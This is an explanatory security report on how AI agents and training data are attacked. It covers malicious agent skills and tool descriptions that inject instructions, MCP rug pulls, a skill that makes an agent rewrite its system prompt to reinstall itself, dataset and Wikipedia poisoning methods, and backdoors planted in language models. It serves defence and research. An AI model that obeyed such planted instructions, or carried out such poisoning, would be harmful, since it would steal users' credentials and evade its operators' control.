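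This works only if the seller accepts conditional orders. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could offer a similar safeguard, carrying out a click only if a specified part of the page still matches what the agent saw. Browsers do not offer this yet, and it would not catch a price that had changed only on the server. Without conditional orders or this browser feature, the agent has to read the total on the last page before payment and, just before it clicks, check that the page still matches what it read.

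A dishonest seller could also accept the condition and charge $700 anyway. A payment card with a $600 limit would stop that charge. If the charge goes through, the user needs evidence of what the agent agreed to. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), new payment protocols record what a person has authorised an agent to buy, and a dispute can depend on what the agent was shown and what it accepted. An order that includes a price limit provides part of that evidence in writing.

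## How have approved tools and instructions been changed to attack AI agents?

A changed tool description can give an agent a new task, not just a wrong fact as a changed price would. The agent's language model receives one long text that combines the operator's rules, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the pages the agent has opened and any loaded skills (add-ons made of written instructions, often with some code). Developers train models to give the operator's rules more weight than a web page, but no firm barrier separates instructions from information. A sentence in a tool's description can therefore steer an agent much as a user's request would.

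Suppose a currency tool is described as "returns today's exchange rate". Its publisher later adds a sentence to the description saying that travel bookings also require the user's passport number in the notes field. The tool's code hasn't changed, but an agent that follows the new sentence will send passport numbers to the publisher.

Skills influence an agent even more, because their purpose is to tell it what to do. According to The Hacker News, an agent gives a skill roughly the same authority as the user's own prompt and follows it with the user's permissions. As *skills registry threat models* (2026) explains, if a user has let an agent run commands, edit files and use the network during a session, every skill in that session can do all three. Some formats even let a skill list the tools it may use without asking, so a new version can approve its own tool use. Unit 42, the research group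 of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that a malicious skill can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in, without having to break into them.

### The AIR experiment

The best-known demonstration comes from AIR, a company that sells security for agent add-ons. On June 22, 2026, its researchers Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published *The Story of Skills*, which describes an attack they ran on real users with a harmless payload. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compares their account with the traces the attack left on GitHub, which hosts the skill's files.

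The skill was presented as a way to build a brand's landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. It instructed the agent to read the Stitch documentation first, treat it as the "ground truth", install the software if it was missing, and not give the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same instructions for new software. Only the address of the documentation was wrong, because it was on a domain that AIR owned, with a name similar to the product's.

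At first, AIR pointed that address to Google's genuine documentation. It then submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills, and it was added a few days later. The collection had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. An Instagram advert brought the skill to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once many people had installed it, AIR replaced the documentation with a page that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

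AIR had tested the skill with scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and with those built into skills.sh, a large skill marketplace. All of them rated it safe. They had examined the skill's instructions and packaged files, but not the page it linked to. Checking that page would not have helped, because at the time the link led to Google's real documentation. The skill never changed, so its digest would have matched before and after the attack.

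The address did not belong to Google even on the first day, so a reviewer who knew where Stitch's documentation is hosted would have had reason to reject the skill. This case differs from the documentation page in the first section, where the operator's judgement on Monday was sound.

AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, based on the email addresses that the script sent back. This is better evidence than an install counter, because a reply means that an agent had fetched the new page and run the script. But an email address identifies a person, not an agent, so the total depends on how AIR treated repeated replies and people with several agents. Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure, though the method would work just as well if the true number were 2,000. AIR also had a reason to want a large number. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill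 passed every security scanner* notes that the company was launching a managed skill marketplace and ended its write-up with a pitch for it. Sequoia Capital, which invested in AIR, also uses the experiment in *Partnering with Air* to explain why the company is needed.

Links to other people's pages can also make a skill harmful when its author intended no harm. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case found by the company Manifold Security. A placeholder domain is a stand-in address that an author writes into an example, usually without owning it, so someone else controls what an agent finds there. The redirects were cloaked, meaning the sites showed them only to some visitors, and Manifold observed them on macOS. A reviewer on another kind of computer might have opened the same address and seen nothing wrong.

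### Why a clean scan says little

Scanners check a skill once, at a time the attacker knows, and their results differ even for skills that haven't changed. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and compared five scanners on the 27,111 that all five had examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, but all five flagged only 33.

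Most of the alarms also seem to be false. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two strict scanners had both flagged and had a language model judge whether each skill fitted the project around it. Only 15 cases, about 0.5%, still looked suspicious. Two people then checked a small sample by hand and judged all 18 projects that were still online harmless. An operator who blocked every flagged skill would therefore lose many good ones.

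Judging a skill by its surroundings reduces false alarms, but it probably would not have caught AIR's skill. The score that Holzbauer and colleagues use depends partly on a project's age, activity and popularity. AIR had placed its skill in a collection with 36,000 stars, so the skill would have scored well on popularity because of stars the collection already had.

Orca Security, a cloud security company, exploited the gap between scans at a skill marketplace. The marketplace scanned each skill when it was first listed, and again only when it passed a certain level of popularity. Orca submitted a harmless skill, waited for the scan and then edited the skill's files. The marketplace kept showing the clean result. Orca also faked several thousand installs, which was easy because the counter accepted reports from anyone. Real users then installed the altered skill, and their machines sent a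 harmless message back to Orca.

Those users never had a harmless version. They relied on the marketplace's check, which covered a different text from the one they received. People who installed a skill while it was still harmless could receive a harmful version later, because the marketplace's update command replaced all of a user's skills at once without showing what had changed. Orca also used this weakness in a separate test, where the harmful text arrived with a routine update.

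### The Paperclip copies

Criminals used the same method in July 2026. The fullest account is *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* by Zenity Labs, a security company that found the campaign while testing skills for a conference talk. On July 2, somebody registered a domain and a GitHub organisation with names slightly different from those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied all of Paperclip's public code, including its skills.

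| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 5 | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, identical to the originals. One already shows 2,264 installs. |
| July 6 | The attacker adds harmful code to the surrounding project. The skills' own documents stay clean. |
| July 11 | The attacker adds harmful setup instructions to the skills, which reach eighth place on the marketplace's trending list. |
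| August 1 | Zenity notices the skills, still trending. |
| August 2 | Within 12 hours of Zenity's report, the marketplace and GitHub have removed them. |

The new instructions presented the attacker's version as the only supported way to install Paperclip and told the agent to run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched more than 100 places where developers keep passwords and access keys, and sent what it found to the attacker. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, but referred the agent to a second document whenever Paperclip needed installing. The harmful command was in that document, so a reviewer who read only the main files would have missed it. The attacker could also replace the program on the server at any time without changing the skill again.

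By August 2, the family had more than 1.7 million installs in total, a number that several headlines repeated. It is a poor guide to the number of victims. Zenity Labs says that the counter does not track unique users and that the number of victims is unknown. On July 11, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and all six skills together showed 46,600, so the six counters were nearly equal. This suggests that people, or a script, usually installed the whole family at once. Later, individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each. Even that number may be inflated, since Orca faked installs easily and a three-day-old copy showed a surprising 2,264.

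The attacker also published two ordinary software packages with the same kind of malware. Other researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the altered skills lasted about three weeks. Two packages are too few for a firm comparison, but people have watched package registries for malware for years, and skill marketplaces are new.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, along with hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, one of the skills contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Another replaced one of Claude's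 built-in skills with a copycat without the user's knowledge.

### Skills whose repositories can change hands

An attacker can take over a skill that people already use instead of building up a new skill's reputation. Many marketplaces store only a link to the skill's repository, its project folder on GitHub, and fetch the skill from there at installation. If the owner renames their GitHub account, GitHub redirects old links to the new location, but the old account name can become available. If a stranger registers that name and creates a repository with the same title, the old links lead to the stranger's repository instead. GitHub blocks reuse of the repository's name only if the repository had enough downloads before the account was renamed.

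Holzbauer and colleagues looked for skills exposed to this. They registered the abandoned account names and tested whether GitHub would accept the old repository names, without creating any repositories. They found seven repositories that a stranger could have taken over, and 121 skills depended on them. Among the skills with download figures, the median was 25 downloads and the maximum was 2,032. The study does not show that an attacker had taken over any of these skills. The team kept the account names so that nobody else could use them, and reported the problem to the marketplaces. They probably undercounted, because they had to register accounts by hand and skipped repositories with fewer than five stars.

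AIR later gave a much larger figure in *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report mainly about a way to bypass pinned plugin versions. The report's summary of AIR's earlier work states that 925 skills "were hijacked" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. That wording describes completed takeovers, but the summary names no attacker and presents the result as something AIR "showed". AIR may have taken over the repositories itself as a demonstration, or counted skills that somebody could take over, so the figure is not evidence that criminals hijacked 925 skills.

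The scale is plausible. It averages about 145 agents per skill, which a few popular skills could produce even if most had only a few dozen users. But the summary does not explain how AIR counted agents, and if the number comes from install counters, it has the same weakness as the 1.7 million figure.

A marketplace can prevent this by keeping its own copy of each skill, as ClawHub, one of the three marketplaces Holzbauer and colleagues studied, already does. A stranger then gains nothing by registering an abandoned name, but the original author can still upload a harmful version, as the Paperclip attacker did through GitHub.

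### Tools that change their descriptions

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tools and their descriptions can change as part of normal operation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, and it may run on the user's computer or on somebody else's. When the agent's software connects, the server sends each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and the software passes the descriptions to the model. The server can send a different list at the next connection, or announce during a session that its list has changed. It might do this for good reasons, such as offering more tools after the user logs in or correcting a description that misled agents.

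In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how a server could abuse this, in an attack that became known as a rug pull. Its test server first offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced the tool's description with one containing hidden instructions about WhatsApp, which the agent could reach through a separate, legitimate server. The agent then sent the user's message history to a phone number Invariant had chosen. The changed tool had no access to WhatsApp, but the model reads the descriptions of all its tools together, so text from one server can alter how the model uses another server's tools.

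The November 2025 version of the MCP specification says that servers offering change notices should send one to the agent's software when their list of tools changes. The software can then fetch the new list, but the specification doesn't require it to show the user what changed or ask for approval again. The specification does recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also tells developers not to trust a server's hints about its tools, such as a label marking a tool as read-only, unless they trust the server.

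By late 2025, the main clients offered only limited protection against tools that changed after approval. Claude Code automatically refreshed a server's tools when the server sent notice of a change. The code editor Visual Studio Code asked users to confirm trust again when the settings for starting a server changed. This protects against someone swapping the server for another program, but a server can send a new tool description without changing those settings.

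In August 2025 the security company Check Point described a flaw (CVE-2025-54136) in Cursor, another editor with a built-in agent. A project's settings file in Cursor can list MCP servers, each with a name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and afterwards recognised it by name alone, the same weakness as in the old file-system flaw. Anyone who could edit a shared project could therefore add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it. The new command ran on the colleague's computer each time they opened the project. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 by asking for approval again after any change to an entry. Check Point demonstrated the attack but did not report any victims.

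A real attack followed in September 2025, through the package postmark-mcp. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, but its author had no connection with the company. The first fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the author controlled. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, put the package at about 1,500 downloads a week. Guessing that a fifth of those downloads were in active use, it suggested that some 300 organisations might be using the package.

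The author changed the program without needing to change its description, so software that compared tool descriptions would not have detected the attack. An agent asked to send an invoice still called the right tool with the right recipient, but the tool also sent out a copy, which the model could not see. The attack affected users who updated promptly but not those who stayed on version 1.0.15.

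### Who made the change, and what changed

| Case | Who made the change | What changed | Attack or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR's landing-page skill | Original author | A page the skill links to | Demonstration on real users |
| Orca's skills | Original author | The skill's text | Demonstration on real users |
| Paperclip copies | Original author of the copies | Setup instructions and surrounding code | Attack |
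| postmark-mcp | Original author | The tool's program | Attack |
| Invariant's fact tool | Original author | The tool's description | Demonstration |
| Abandoned repositories (Holzbauer and colleagues) | A possible new owner | Potentially the whole skill | Weakness found, no known attack |
| AIR's 925 skills | A new owner, not named | Potentially the whole skill | Unclear |
| Cursor flaw | Anyone able to edit a shared project | The command that starts a server | Demonstration |

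In each of the two confirmed attacks, one party controlled the add-on from the beginning, so a check for a new owner would have found no change. A good track record was no protection either, since postmark-mcp's publisher had built one up over fifteen versions. An operator therefore cannot rely on the publisher's identity alone. Two cases cannot show how attackers usually work, and an attack through a well-known project that changed hands might do more damage than either.

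Cases of intruders changing a trusted source are harder to find in this record, though a campaign from November 2026 comes close. An article in Taiwan's *Liberty Times*, *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), reports that AIR found counterfeit versions of popular coding skills containing a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. The trojan stole developers' access credentials and then infected other software projects, and AIR counted 487 affected GitHub repositories. The counterfeits differ from the cases above because there is no evidence that they were ever harmless. But if someone already trusted one of the infected projects, an outsider had made that project harmful while its owner's name stayed the same.

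Many attackers do not start with a harmless version. Unit 42 cites a February 2026 report by Bitdefender, another security company, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first weeks of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. That share is far higher than Holzbauer and colleagues' results suggest, but their repository check left out ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and covered a later period. Scanning skills at submission is still worth doing against these attackers. It is much less useful against those willing to wait, and the Paperclip attacker waited only six days after the skills first appeared.

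Removing a harmful skill from a marketplace does not remove it from the computers of people who installed it. Zenity Labs warns that copies of the Paperclip instructions may remain on those computers and in other people's projects. In September 2026, three months after AIR published the results of its experiment, Hoppe found that AIR's skill file was still in the GitHub collection and still sent agents to AIR's domain for instructions. If AIR lets the domain's registration lapse, the next owner will control the instructions those agents receive.

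## How does altered web content get into training data?

A lapsed domain can also affect what a model learns. Developers train large models on text and images from the web, and months or years can pass between when someone picks a page for a dataset and when a developer downloads it. Anyone who changes the page before the download can change the training data without editing the dataset's own files.

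How altered content gets into training data depends on the form of the dataset. Some datasets list a web address and a caption or label for each image, and every user downloads the images separately from the web. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion image addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies of such collections raises copyright and privacy problems. Other datasets are snapshots of the content itself, which Wikipedia and Common Crawl publish regularly, so everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same text.

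*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023; published at a leading security conference in 2024) shows two ways an attacker could get altered web content into training data. It is the founding study of the subject. Hundreds of earlier papers had examined the effects of altered training data, but they assumed that an attacker could alter it. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes the content at a dataset's links, so that users download something other than what the maintainer saw. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot copies it.

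### Buying the domains behind a dataset

When an image dataset is published as a list of links and captions, the list stays fixed, but anyone who buys one of its expired domains can serve new images at the old addresses. The buyer doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase gets the new images. The buyer can't change the captions, because they are stored in the list itself.

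Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if no lookup found a record for it. They then calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains that offered the most images per dollar. They left out domains that speculators already held.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
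|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

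Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released during the study, and an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images that day for under $1,000, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

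An altered image does harm only if somebody downloads it. To find out how often that happens, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, answering them all with a "not found" error. They received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from general web crawlers. They counted a download only when one IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled, including at least one from each of the six domains, and at least half of its requests were for images in the dataset. By this rule, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The rule misses anyone who spread a download over several machines or fetched only part of a dataset, as most people do with the largest ones.

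They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. They trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on a private copy of LAION-400M that they had altered. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they took 1,000 images that were hosted on buyable domains and had the word in their captions, and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. The trained model gave the false label to six of the ten pictures. In the same training run, they used another 1,000 images per picture to try to make a safety filter reject ten harmless pictures as indecent, and this worked for nine.

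Each attack altered only about 0.00025% of the dataset, so the test is convincing evidence that a tiny share can be enough. The 60% success rate is a rough estimate because it comes from ten pictures and one trained model. The true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%. The attack also costs more than the $60 suggests, because the buyer needs domains with the right captions, which may not be the cheapest ones. The researchers kept the cost of the domains within $1,000.

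### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now returned different images. They had the original images for CC3M, and among the domains hosting more than ten of them, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advert. An exact comparison of the files produced two more candidates, but both still belonged to their old owners, who had let the registration lapse for a while and had re-encoded the images.

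They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M either, but that search was weaker. Nobody had saved the original images, so the team compared numerical summaries of them. An attacker might be able to alter an image while keeping its summary nearly the same. The team also inspected only a few thousand of the 5.6 million domains.

No case seems to have been confirmed since. The papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed below rely on simulations and on models that the researchers poisoned themselves. The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that nobody has tried. Many poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could test the model for a long time without seeing the behaviour.

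### What digests protect and what they cost

A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 digest of each image alongside its address, so that the user's software can discard any image that doesn't match. This works if the maintainer is honest and saw the image before any attack, and if the user's software makes the comparison. The conference's reviewers criticized the paper because the attack succeeds only where this standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protection had been missing from every large dataset of the past decade.

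Requiring images to match their original digests protects users, but it also excludes images that changed for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the copies from 2018. A user who required matching digests would lose the other 1.8 million, or about 60% of the images still available. The researchers' search suggests that few if any of the changes were attacks. Sites may have resized their pictures or compressed them differently.

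A dataset less than five years old should lose less, but the figures for LAION-400M are hard to interpret. By April 2022, five months after its release, about 175 million of its images, or 43% of the list, differed from the originals. Four months later the number had risen only to 183 million. Changes by publishers alone would probably have produced a steadier rise, so part of the first difference may come from how the two copies were processed. The test was also sensitive, counting an image as changed if its summary scored below 0.99 for similarity.

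A perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, would reject fewer good images. COYO-700M includes these hashes, but they offer little protection against an attacker, who can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, SHA-256 digests were published for six datasets: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Users can ignore both the digests and the option. LAION-400M's maintainers made the digests optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. PubFig and FaceScrub had digests before the warning, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only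 one used them at all. Three link-based datasets released in 2023, after the warning, had no digests. The paper doesn't cover what maintainers have done since.

Most of the text that language models learn from is vulnerable at a different point, before the crawler visits the page. Datasets such as FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 contain the text itself, taken almost entirely from Common Crawl, so their users don't fetch the original pages again, and changing a page after the crawl has no effect on them. If an attacker changes the page before the crawl, a digest computed afterwards won't reveal it, because the digest is computed from the altered text.

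### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a harmful edit made at a random time would rarely last until the next snapshot. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when to make the edit so that the snapshot would include it.

In 2022 the English Wikipedia's snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several jobs ran in parallel, and each copied its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers. Let t_0 be the time the current snapshot starts and t_i the time it reaches article i, and let t_0,prev and t_i,prev be the same times for the previous snapshot. Because the jobs kept the same order and nearly the same speed, each article came up about as long after the start as it had the time before:

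t_i − t_0 ≈ t_i,prev − t_0,prev

Adding t_0 to both sides gives the prediction:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Suppose the previous snapshot started at 1:00 and reached an article at 10:20, nine hours and twenty minutes later. If the current one starts at 2:00, it should reach the article at about 11:20.

Wikipedia publishes the starting times but not when the previous snapshot copied each article (t_i,prev), so the attacker has to infer this from the edit history. The snapshot must have copied the article after the last edit it contains and before the first edit it lacks. Those two edits may be days apart, but each job copies its articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. A straight line fitted through these ranges gave the copying time to within 27 minutes on average. Predictions for the next snapshot were mostly accurate to about half an hour but tended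 to be late, because each snapshot ran slightly faster than the one before.

The attacker then has to edit before the snapshot is taken, but the earlier the edit, the more time editors have to undo it. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit comments to estimate how quickly editors revert changes. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. The researchers tried shifting all the edits earlier or later by the same amount, calculated the share that would end up in the snapshot, and kept the highest, 6.5%.

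The 6.5% figure is roughly the chance that a single edit to an average article would succeed. The team made cautious assumptions about timing. Where they knew only a range for the snapshot's arrival, they counted any edit after the start of the range as too late and assumed that editors had until the end of the range to undo the rest. They also allowed only one attempt per article. But they raised the estimate by choosing the best shift with hindsight and ignoring the limits and blocks that Wikipedia imposes on suspicious accounts. An attacker could not expect to alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia, but one interested in a few articles might do better than 6.5% by trying again after each reversion.

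Estimates for the 35 other Wikipedias in the analysis ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Snapshots of smaller Wikipedias take less time and run at a steadier speed, so their timing is easier to predict. Some of the lowest estimates, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may be misleadingly low because wikis with few edits give wide ranges, which lead the cautious method to produce a very low figure.

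### Making snapshots harder to exploit

One defence is to copy the articles in random order. Edits in the English data last 2.5 hours on average. If the snapshot takes 24 hours, it has about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of including an edit of that length, so the defence protects roughly 90% of the articles.

This doesn't necessarily make matters worse, even though the attack on the predictable snapshot succeeds only 6.5% of the time, because that figure isn't comparable to the 10%. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate of what an attacker can achieve, while the 10% is a simple average that isn't biased either way. The 90% also assumes that an attacker won't use a series of accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it.

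The other defence is to delay the snapshot's release. Wikipedia would copy the articles, wait a day, and apply only the corrections that trusted editors made during that time, so that an attacker could not use the delay to delete good text. Carlini and colleagues calculate that lengthening the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits reverted from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot.

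These estimates use reversion times only for edits that somebody did revert, so the 90% leaves out every bad edit that nobody noticed. An inconspicuous false statement can last for months, and neither defence would give much protection against it.

In January 2026, Wikimedia dropped its mid-month snapshot and began publishing files from a new export system, apparently for reasons unrelated to poisoning (Wikimedia Foundation, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) lists the aims as guaranteeing a level of service and retiring the old export. Neither document mentions poisoning, random order or a waiting period.

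The change cuts an attacker's chances from twenty-four a year to twelve, but otherwise it may not help much. The new system draws on a table of current pages that the Wikimedia Foundation updates every day, described in its *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). If an export uses the table as it stood at a fixed time, one deadline applies to every article, and the attacker no longer has to predict when a job will reach each one. The pages-articles file, a widely used file of current article text, stays on the old system, where the formula presumably still works.

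The new files come with SHA-256 digests, which the foundation added as part of *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Users can check these to confirm that they have received the file Wikimedia exported, but a file that contains a bad edit also has a valid digest. The new system also exports full edit histories, which are more useful here. A training team that has the next month's history can apply the waiting period itself, by taking each article as it stood at the snapshot and undoing any edit that others reverted in the following days.

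### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of one kind of backdoor attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously measured poison by that share, which suggested that larger datasets were safer.

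Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The team trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 of these documents. At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 documents and failed with 100, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. An attack that needed 0.1%, the share used in an earlier study, would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

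This is probably because larger models train on more clean data but also learn more from each example. The same pattern appeared when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when poisoned fine-tuning data made a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Headlines about 250 documents can mislead because it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could make a model leak data or would be enough for much larger frontier models.

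Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. About half a million short documents, or 0.1% of the web text, were poisoned. These were written in ordinary prose, for instance as a note about a software change, and presented a command as the right response to a certain situation. The command downloads and runs a script from a given server.

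One backdoor's trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might include. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the harmful command on 92.7% of such prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. These figures count any prompt on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt is lower. The other backdoor's trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. It worked on 10.5% of prompts for the largest agent.

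With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still triggered the planted behaviour on 1.4% of prompts, compared with none when the string was absent. That result comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues didn't test the file-path trigger with so few documents. An attacker would probably need far more than 250 documents to plant this behaviour reliably in models of this size. Whether a much larger model would need fewer is unknown, though the trend with size is worrying.

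The model learns only the script's address, so the attacker can rewrite the script long after the developer finishes testing the model, just as the Paperclip attacker could rewrite the program on his server.

Adding clean data does not reliably prevent backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter agent, using different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but backdoors became common from about 1,000. The clean examples helped hide the backdoor by teaching the agent to behave normally without the trigger.

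*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a stronger version of this effect. The researchers fine-tuned small models to adopt a planted persona and measured how often it appeared together with the name Michael. With up to 1,000 clean examples in the mixture, the two appeared together at most 8.3% of the time. With 20,000, the rate was 71.9% for one model and 77.3% for the other. Clean examples had this effect only when they were of the same kind as the poisoned ones; general instruction data did not.

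The share of poisoned text still matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models with and without corrupted text and compared how well they predicted clean text. The relative damage Δ followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the share of poisoned text and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. A fixed number of poisoned documents is a smaller share of a larger dataset, so dataset size offers some protection against this kind of damage.

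### Getting the documents into a crawl

Wikipedia is a small part of modern training data, making up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. If poisoning depends on the number of altered documents rather than their share of the data, that small share offers little protection. At a success rate of 6.5% per edit, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 of them into a snapshot. That many edits in a day or so would probably attract attention, especially if they were gibberish.

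Comment sections offer a wider target. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a planted comment would get from a web page into a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the planted comments on those pages survived when software extracted the text.
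- 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%. On that estimate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages.

He would have to write far fewer comments, because most of the 190,000 pages have no comment section and a program can skip them. On pages that have one, the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so about 6,300 comments would be enough if every site accepted them, but many would not. For ethical reasons, the researchers replaced existing comments in stored pages instead of posting on live sites. Their estimate therefore leaves out logins, spam filters and moderators, as well as the chance that the crawler never returns to the page. Their comments also averaged under 40 words, much shorter than the documents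 Souly and colleagues used, so 250 of them might not have the same effect.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on such comments, which favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company. Ordinary instruction training then removed much of the effect, and more of it in larger models. About 40% of the shift survived in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. However, they planted a fixed command tied to a trigger, while Graf and colleagues planted a general preference, and both studies used models far smaller than commercial ones.

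Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, the kind used in the 250-document result, but about two thirds of the false claims written in natural language kept their meaning.

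## How long can a harmful edit stay in a trusted wiki page?

An attacker whose false statement goes unnoticed doesn't have to time it to a snapshot, because it will still be there for the next one and for any agent that opens the live page. People sometimes call this a sleeper edit, a loose term that covers hoax articles about people or things that don't exist, small false changes to genuine articles, and edits by accounts that first built up a good record. Researchers have measured the first two, but there is much less evidence on the third. Most of the research concerns Wikipedia, and a wiki with fewer people watching it may do worse.

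### Why average correction times mislead

Wikipedia's editors undo most bad edits quickly. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) counted 16,381 article edits by newcomers that somebody later reverted by restoring the earlier text. About 77% of these edits lasted less than 48 hours.

Such figures describe the typical bad edit, but readers are much more likely to meet an untypical one, because a statement that stays up for a year has far more chances to be read than one that lasts an hour. Suppose vandals make 1,000 false edits to equally popular pages:

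| Edits | Each lasts | Total hours online | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 1 hour | 950 | 1% |
| 40 | 1 week | 6,720 | 7% |
| 10 | 1 year | 87,600 | 92% |

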